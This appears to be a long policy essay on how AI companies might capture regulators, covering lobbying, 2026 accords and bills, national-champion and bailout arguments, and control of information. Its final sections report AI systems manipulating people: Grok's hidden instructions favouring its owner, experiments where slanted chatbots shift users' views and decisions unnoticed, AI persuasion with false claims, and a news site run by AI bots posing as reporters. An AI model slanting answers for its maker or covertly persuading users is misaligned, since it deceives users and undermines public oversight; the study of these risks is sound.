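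Suppose a law requires every frontier AI company to report dangerous failures to a regulator within a week. One company already did this and lobbied for the law so that its rivals would have the same compliance costs. The company benefits, but if the public interest required prompt reports, the law moved policy toward the public interest and was not capture. It would have been capture if officials had planned to publish the reports and the company had persuaded them, without good reason, to keep them secret.

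People also have motives for alleging capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) argues that the losers of a policy fight often apply the label differently from the winners. AI companies and investors have accused competitors of seeking capture.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, though they think false accusations are more common. Its requirement of intent is a particular problem here, because power can accumulate lawfully without anyone planning it. Officials who spend years talking mainly to AI engineers may adopt the engineers' assumptions even if no company set out to change their minds. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, but it could leave the public as poorly protected as capture would.

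### The channels in AI

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February of that year. Most came from American research institutions, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two were current or former congressional staffers, and four worked in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

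| Channel | Interviews in which experts called it important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The ranking reflects what experts noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before anyone was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, and before the AI super PACs existed. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy. They were more worried about weak or absent rules than about rules designed to exclude competitors.

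Technical information matters to several of these channels because companies know far more than anyone else about how their models behave. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models and that developers revealed little about their training data. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Companies can also publicise examples of responsible use that make new rules look unnecessary.

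Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they analyzed 2,664 substantive comments about 40 potential federal AI regulations. Comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments did.

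Their result doesn't show whose advice the agencies followed. Earlier research they review on federal rules in general found that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text. Companies can also present their views in private or through trade associations, whose comments cited about three times as many legal sources as those from individual businesses. Agencies may cite comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

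*The revolving door* is the movement of staff between companies and government. Officials who hope for a job in industry may avoid offending a future employer, and those who have just left government know which former colleagues to lobby. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticised the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The case shows intent and action, but showing capture would also require evidence that the lobbying made the law worse.

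The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024. Some expected it to matter more once agencies had AI rules to interpret, because a company's success might depend on how officials read a single line. A strict ban on moves between companies and government would make it harder for governments to hire people who understand the technology. Companies can also help pay for technical staff inside government. The former congressional staffer said such expertise sometimes makes extreme regulation less likely, which could reflect sound advice, loyalty to the funder, or both.

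*Funding for research and evaluation* can influence officials indirectly. Academics who study large models often need a company's money or computing power. The company can support those who already agree with it and leave its critics with less, without telling anyone what to conclude. One researcher recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large percentage had. Auditors face a similar difficulty when they depend on fees and access from the companies they assess.

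*Standard-setting* favours companies because they can afford to send more experts to the bodies that write technical standards. A company can also set a standard by acting first. Interviewees worried that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, were setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation is often beneficial, but it becomes a problem if lawmakers treat what companies already do as the most that can be asked of them.

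*Rules that burden small rivals* were Stigler's main concern. His fellow economist Sam Peltzman points out that even useful rules can have this effect. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe more easily than small ones can, and the financial reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written specifically for AI would likewise entrench companies such as Google. He would rely instead on general laws about fraud, contracts and harm.

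This argument is weaker for frontier models because few small companies could afford to build them anyway. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. Only three of their interviewees discussed effects on competition. A high computing threshold, like the one in the leading federal bill, would also exempt small developers. Dickinson's concern applies better to rules for the many smaller companies that build products on top of these models.

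*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws. Such instances can be evidence of effort and intent. But an executive's complaint about red tape, for example, amounts to capture only if policy then moves against the public interest, partly because of what industry did.

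### Three cases from 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

One reasonable view is that the public interest requires someone outside a company to have the power to stop it from running a dangerous system. The accord gives no outsider that power. But no federal law previously required these measures, so the accord may still have been an improvement. The accord would look like capture if records showed that officials had drafted binding duties and the companies had persuaded them to accept promises instead. It would also count against the companies if they used the accord to lobby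 against legislation.

The case for capture would be weaker if the White House had never wanted binding rules. Trump had dismissed the need for AI guardrails earlier that month, whereas OpenAI had publicly called for mandatory national rules. However, public statements are weak evidence of what a company wants. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

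OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on private oversight of AI. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal to register AI auditors with the state.

Supporters of private oversight can argue that it reduces the risk of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator could be captured by AI companies, or by professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. But private regulators may be vulnerable too. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license competing private regulators, and acknowledges that these regulators would sell services to the companies they oversee and might help those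 companies cheat. Governments would still have to supervise the regulators, although watching five or ten regulators may be easier than watching a thousand companies.

The two companies' support for the bills doesn't show whether they sought capture. If the public interest requires auditors who can report bad news without losing their income, the best evidence would be the amendments and who asked for them. Pressing for a broad legal defence in return for an easy certificate, or for the freedom to choose the most lenient certifier, would suggest that the companies sought capture. Accepting strict independence rules that disadvantaged them would suggest that they didn't.

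The companies' offer to host outside evaluators is different because it involves no public rule. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding such evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not others did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The offer can't yet be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, but it could contribute to capture if officials relied on the evaluators instead of doing their own inspections.

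It would then matter who chose and paid the evaluators, what they could see, and whether they could publish without permission. If a company removed an evaluator after a critical report and kept citing the scheme to oppose government inspections, that would be strong evidence of attempted capture. It would be evidence against attempted capture if evaluators published damaging findings and kept their access, and if the companies supported giving a public agency the same access by law. This test applies to Anthropic's offer too, despite the company's record of supporting regulation.

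### Signs that governments can still act

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models by demanding information, evaluating models and imposing fines. Wei and colleagues note that industry had fought the regulation of such models, so these powers are good evidence against strong capture. They don't rule out weak capture, since companies also sought exemptions and a higher computing threshold during the negotiations. In July the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Calling the delay capture would require showing that it harmed the public and that industry helped bring it about.

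Illinois has put AI audits into law, whereas the White House accord relies on promises. The law is stronger evidence against capture if the companies resisted it. If they welcomed it, better evidence would be what auditors can examine and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating the industry. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, one day after the accord. According to Axios, it had been under way for weeks. When the White House accepted unenforceable promises from these companies, a federal agency was already investigating them under laws it could enforce. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies have captured the federal government as a whole. The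 inquiry could still end without action, in which case the reasons would deserve the same scrutiny as the accord.

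## National champion status and the race with China

A national champion is a company that a state favours and protects because the state considers the company's success a national interest. Officials who see a company this way may help it without making it bargain for that help, and may hesitate to enforce rules against it.

AI companies usually argue for this treatment in four steps: the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, only American companies can keep it ahead, whatever slows them therefore slows the country, and so the government should remove the obstacle or pay for what is missing. Someone could accept the first two steps and still reject a particular request, because some rules cost companies money without affecting the race and others are worth a delay. A company that wants help for itself alone also has to show that a rival couldn't do the job as well.

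### How a threat escapes ordinary debate

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, explains why this argument can be so effective. Under the theory, a speaker declares that something people value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. When securitisation is complete, officials set aside rules that would normally bind them.

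Speakers are more likely to succeed if they have authority, present a deadline and a way out, and can point to something their audience already fears. The theory doesn't address whether the threat is real. It also doesn't cover every policy defended by mentioning China. For example, a subsidy that Congress debates for months and then passes has gone through ordinary politics.

Officials may have their own reasons to accept the claim. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that states often prefer to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them, because the companies' technology strengthens the state against its rivals.

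### The race argument in company submissions

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote the company's reply. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although he conceded that it was at best on par with several American models.

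Lehane tied most of his requests to this threat. He counted 781 AI bills in the states and argued that such laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He wanted the federal government to shield companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily cooperated with it. He also suggested exempting data centres from environmental review, with measures "such as a national security waiver". The waiver is the clearest example of the exceptional measures that securitisation theory describes.

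He also called American companies' ability to train on copyrighted works under fair use a matter of national security. The fair use doctrine permits some copying without the owner's consent. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lacked fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument shows at most that American companies need access to the data, not that they should get it without paying.

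OpenAI's rivals used the same argument to ask for different things. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models. Google wanted federal preemption and fair use, but complained that export controls burdened American cloud companies. Each company's advice suited its business. Anthropic, for example, sells no chips, so tighter controls would do it little harm and would hold back its Chinese competitors.

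OpenAI's Sam Altman changed his advice to Congress as the race became more prominent. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with Altman beside him. Under the plan, OpenAI and its partners would spend $500 billion on American data centres. Private investors would provide the money, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help get the power supply built. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before.

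In a second letter to the White House, Lehane (2025) wrote that by October Stargate had six announced sites with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity. He asked the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year to close an "electron gap" with China. He noted that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. The comparison overstates the difference in usable electricity, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time. But the gap would still be large after correcting for this.

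### What the government granted

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with what happened.

| OpenAI's request in March 2025 | Outcome | Can it be traced to OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | Congress hasn't granted it; the White House has attacked state laws by other means | Not to OpenAI alone, since much of the industry asked |
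| A single "front door" to government for AI companies | Granted in June 2025 | Possibly |
| Keep a three-tier system for AI exports, with fewer limits on friendly countries | The administration scrapped the system but promoted exports | No |
| Protection for training on copyrighted works | The plan left it out | No |
| Faster permits for data centres | Largely granted by an order in July 2025 | Doubtful, since officials had already begun |
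| Guarantees and credit for AI infrastructure | The same order called for financial support; officials later ruled out a bailout | Doubtful, since OpenAI was endorsing the administration's ideas |
| Faster security approval and more federal purchases | Partly granted | Not to OpenAI alone |

The "front door" is the closest match. Lehane had suggested remaking the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, as a point of contact that would also check foreign models for backdoors and malign influence. Three months later the department renamed the institute, made it the industry's main contact in government, and assigned it to look for the same problems in foreign models. OpenAI may have given officials the idea, but they might have reached it themselves, and the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) shows how many others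 were offering advice.

Federal policy on land and permits is harder to credit to OpenAI, because President Biden had already ordered agencies to find federal sites for AI data centres in January 2025, two months before the company's submission. Trump's July order replaced Biden's, opened federal land to data centres and sped up environmental reviews.

OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary access to its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). The House proposal would preempt state laws for three years but require more of AI developers in return. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that frontier developers would have to publish plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review, while states could still regulate how people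 use AI.

A company can invoke national security and still have its request handled through ordinary politics, as happened with copyright. The Action Plan didn't mention copyright, although Trump said in a speech that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article. Courts kept deciding cases under existing law. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies wasn't, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

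The race argument can also support opposite policies. Anthropic said chip sales would help China catch up. Nvidia said the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Trump sided with Nvidia in December 2025. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Officials could agree that China was a threat and still disagree about chip sales, so lobbying and personal access could affect the decision.

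### The argument over a backstop

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that she hoped for a federal "backstop" for the company's investments. Such a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper because taxpayers would cover some of the lenders' losses. Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would replace it.

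Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. This is hard to reconcile with the March submission, in which Lehane had supported "government offtake and guarantees" for AI infrastructure, along with loans and tax credits. Under an offtake agreement, the government promises to buy what a project will produce, in this case computing power. In his October letter, sent nine days before Friar spoke, Lehane requested a tax credit for AI data centres. He also requested loans and guarantees, but for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers.

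By late 2026 opposition to a rescue of the AI industry had become a campaign issue. On 29 October, House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against one. Casar's draft (2026) would have Congress refuse extra money or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions that AI losses had pushed towards insolvency, and it calls for help for workers and others who would suffer. *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (Congressional Progressive Caucus, 2026) lists Valerie Foushee among the sponsors. She evidently opposes a rescue even though Public First supported her in her primary.

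The resolution isn't binding, and even if it were, a later Congress could reverse it in a crisis. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar measure in the Senate. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that AI makes up about 3.6% of the American economy and would receive almost $1 trillion of investment in 2026. If that investment collapsed, lawmakers who had promised to let companies fail would face pressure from pension funds, banks and laid-off workers.

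A government can also help struggling companies without giving them money. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They call a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 a covert bailout. That seems too broad a use of the term, since the bill would also help other builders of energy projects. The term better fits another of their examples, the White House's request that month for agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. They argue that this would protect AI developers from paying for damage their own models cause.

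### Too important to fail or to regulate

A company is too important to fail when its collapse would do so much harm that the government would rather pay to prevent it. It is too important to regulate when officials think that enforcing a rule against it would harm the country more than letting the company break it.

A government that would rescue a company may still regulate it strictly. Large banks can count on help in a crisis, but they must accept inspections and hold enough capital to absorb losses. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to have a federal charter like a bank's, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. The reverse is also possible, since officials might be afraid to restrain the only company with a vital military model, yet have no reason to save its shareholders. If the company went bankrupt, a new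 owner could run its models and data centres.

Sacks's reply to Friar gives a reason to think that no single frontier company is too important to fail. That reason is weaker for the industry as a whole, because several companies could fail together if they had borrowed from the same lenders against the same optimistic forecasts.

A rescue can also remove insiders from control. In 2009 the US government made General Motors' chief executive resign as a condition of further aid. It then took about 60% of the reorganised company, while the old shareholders lost almost everything. Insiders are therefore more likely to accumulate power lawfully if their company is too important to regulate than if it is rescued, because they keep their jobs and face one fewer check.

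### When the state has the upper hand

Champion status gives politicians a reason to control a company as well as to protect it. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then let him stay, and the government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker. Most of the $8.9 billion it paid came from grants that Intel had already been promised, so the company had to give up shares for money it had expected to receive free. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so its leverage came more from the grants and the president's threats than from the shares.

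OpenAI offered the US government a stake in the company before anyone had forced it to. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, reports that Altman suggested OpenAI and other leading developers each give the government 5%. OpenAI's stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Altman presented this as a way to share the gains from AI with the public, and Trump called public stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing".

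A government stake in AI companies would let taxpayers profit if those companies came to dominate the economy. But the government would also lose money whenever it fined or restricted a company it partly owned. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) adds that a partly government-owned company may expect to be rescued. If the government held a stake in every leading developer, it would have less reason to favour one of them, but more reason to protect them all from regulation and new competitors. Taxing their profits would create some of the same conflict of interest, but it wouldn't tie public wealth to their share prices.

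In November 2026, Trump intervened in Nvidia's choice of chief executive. Jensen Huang had resigned from the post during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage. Lau and colleagues report that the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Huang then owed his job partly to the president. The scandal also led members of both parties to seek stricter limits on chip exports, so fear of China worked against Nvidia, which had profited from the race.

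China's treatment of Ant Group is a harsher example. Ant ran Alipay, a payment service with about a billion users, and was preparing the largest stock market flotation in history. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. The authorities stopped the flotation on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, and made Ant restructure under closer financial supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July.

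The regulators had a serious reason to act, because Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while other lenders carried nearly all the risk. The timing suggests they were also punishing Ma. Whatever their motives, Ant's size and national importance didn't protect it. Alipay kept working throughout, so the government could discipline the owners without depriving the public of the service. An AI company would be harder to discipline this way if only its own staff could run its systems. An American company would also have more protection from the courts than Ant had, which would help it resist both arbitrary punishment and legitimate regulation.

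### The case for helping American companies

There is reason to think that competition with China is a real concern and not an excuse invented by AI companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Advanced AI could help the leading country with cyber operations and weapons design. Even people who distrust American executives may prefer that a country with elections and independent courts hold that lead.

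Some of OpenAI's requests also make sense regardless of who benefits. Lehane's October letter mentions a Midwestern transmission line that took 13 years to complete. New lines would also carry electricity to homes and factories and would still be useful if OpenAI failed, whereas an exemption from a safety law gives the public no such asset. Support is easier to justify if competitors can get it on the same terms, it ends on a fixed date, and the government keeps its power to investigate and regulate the recipients.

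The House applied part of this reasoning in September 2026, when it voted 417 to 3 to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill would require state utility commissions to consider charging large data centres the full cost of supplying their power. Gabe Evans, a Republican sponsor, argued that America needed the infrastructure to "outcompete Communist China", but not at the expense of families and small businesses, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill*.

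In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for slower frontier AI development, and Altman and Musk expressed support. Two days later, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, Trump warned that restrictions could benefit China. AI companies had helped to popularise the argument that the US was in a race with China, but they couldn't stop the president from using it against their own proposals.

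Later that month Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The agreement is modest, and McGuire thinks it may be close to the most that relations allow, but it weakens the claim that competition leaves no room for safety rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

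## Control over what people and officials read

AI companies can also influence governments through what voters and officials read. A company might choose what people see, as a social media feed or search engine does. It might shape the advice its AI models give to suit its own interests. It might also use the models to persuade particular people in individual conversations. Different laws apply to these methods, and outsiders can detect some much more easily than others.

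### Choosing what people see

American law lets platform owners rank posts almost however they like. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform is expressing itself when it decides which posts to show, much as a newspaper editor does. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. It makes the largest platforms explain the main factors in their rankings, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling users, and share data with researchers.

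A company can also pay to be the first source people consult. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google's exclusive deals had illegally protected its monopoly. The default assistant on a phone could have even more influence, because it usually gives one answer, while a search engine lists several sources.

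The best evidence that ranking can change opinions comes from an experiment on X in 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought the platform, then called Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*, the sample was 4,965 and these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour.

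Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, says this is because users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. The experiment did not change people's party identification.

Experiments on other platforms have mostly found little effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes one in which the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between the parties for up to three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers greatly reduced the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, but this didn't make the users less polarised. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes three experiments with YouTube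 recommendations, which also found only limited effects. But these experiments mainly looked for polarisation, and a feed that moved everyone's views in the same direction wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between the parties.

The X experiment doesn't show that Musk wanted the feed to favour conservatives, because an algorithm designed only to keep people scrolling might also favour them. The evidence that he interfered with the ranking of his own posts is more direct. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer, relying on people inside the company, reported that engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden.

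Outsiders can measure a feed's political lean without the owner's help. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* used automated Twitter accounts with no political preferences. Accounts that began by following left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre, while those that began on the right stayed there. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used data from volunteers. Among 51 far-left volunteers, the algorithm amplified posts from far-left friends by about 22%, although with so few people the true figure could be from 5% to 43%.

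These methods can show that a feed is slanted, but proving that anyone intended the slant would take internal records or a witness. The methods also depend on access to the platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Advice that leans

No general American law requires a chatbot to be impartial, so a company may tell its model to favour a policy. Consumer protection law might apply if the company advertised the model as neutral while secretly slanting it. EU law bans some manipulative AI techniques, but only when they distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

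Biased assistants can change what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both the posts and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

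A larger test followed in March 2026, with 2,582 participants across two experiments, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Participants' views shifted towards the assistant's position by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept its suggestions, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Few participants noticed the bias, and warning them beforehand or telling them afterwards didn't reduce the effect.

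*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions as well as opinions. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and asked each to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants drafted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot, and then made a final one. The researchers had secretly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5.

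People moved their budgets towards the chatbot's politics even when it conflicted with their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Recognising the bias didn't protect people, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

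When participants discussed obscure policies that liberals tend to support, even the neutral version of the chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. A company that tries to build a neutral assistant may therefore still influence its users.

These experiments measured opinions or decisions immediately after people used the assistant, so they don't show how long the effects lasted. The researchers also chose the biases themselves, and none of the experiments tested whether a commercial assistant favours the company that made it or whether such a bias would be as persuasive.

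Outsiders can look for a slant in a model's answers by asking several models the same questions. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok would divide social budgets in Spain and Germany. Researchers could similarly detect a model that consistently recommended lighter rules for AI companies than its rivals did. Detection would be harder if all the leading models shared the slant, or if a model showed it only to certain customers. A ministry's conversations with its assistant are normally private, so only the ministry and perhaps the vendor could examine them.

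### Grok and its owner

xAI's chatbot Grok provides the clearest public record of an assistant's answers moving towards its owner's views. In February 2025 users discovered that its hidden instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added this without approval, and the company removed it.

In May, Grok's replies on unrelated topics began to include claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posted about. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions. Nobody has publicly shown that Musk ordered either change. Even if xAI's account is right, one employee could alter what millions of people read without anyone stopping the change before it took effect.

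Musk's own role was more visible in July. When Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, he called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day the answer was low birth rates, a favourite concern of his. The New York Times put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left. Musk evidently wanted to change some of Grok's political answers and succeeded with at least one, but he didn't move all of them in the same direction.

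He also had trouble controlling the results. That same week, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and the company apologised. In November Grok began rating Musk above famous athletes and thinkers, which he blamed on manipulative prompts from users. Poor control could also explain why Grok 4 tended to consult his opinions, which xAI called unintended.

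Users noticed most of these episodes within days because Grok posts many of its replies publicly and the behaviour was crude. A slight preference in how it summarised a bill could go unnoticed for much longer. Publishing Grok's instructions helps outsiders check for such preferences, but it wouldn't reveal one that came from training.

### Persuading one person at a time

An American company may lawfully use AI to argue for the policies it wants. Election advertisements normally have to name their sponsor, but those rules probably would not cover a chatbot's private conversation about the merits of a bill. Such conversations would also be hard to study, because there is no equivalent of Google's public library of political advertisements, which Koltai used to compare the AI super PACs' messages to Democrats and Republicans.

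AI can already be more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several frontier models, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

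| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Most later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. These sessions narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but didn't close it.

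AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners were giving them inaccurate information. A persuasive chatbot's honesty may therefore depend more on the company that builds it than on its audience's scepticism.

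In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

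Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had access to an AI company's models, the company could gain influence by deciding which positions the models would argue for. Suppose both sides in a dispute over state AI laws used the same assistant, and it wrote excellent arguments for federal preemption but weak ones against it. The company could then affect the outcome without contacting voters itself.

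### A news site without reporters

The best-documented attempt to use AI against the industry's critics was an unpopular news site. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an interview request from "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus and forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) found no sign that Chen existed. The site had published 94 articles since late December without naming an author or editor. An AI-detection program classified 69% of them as entirely AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written, and three articles as human-written.

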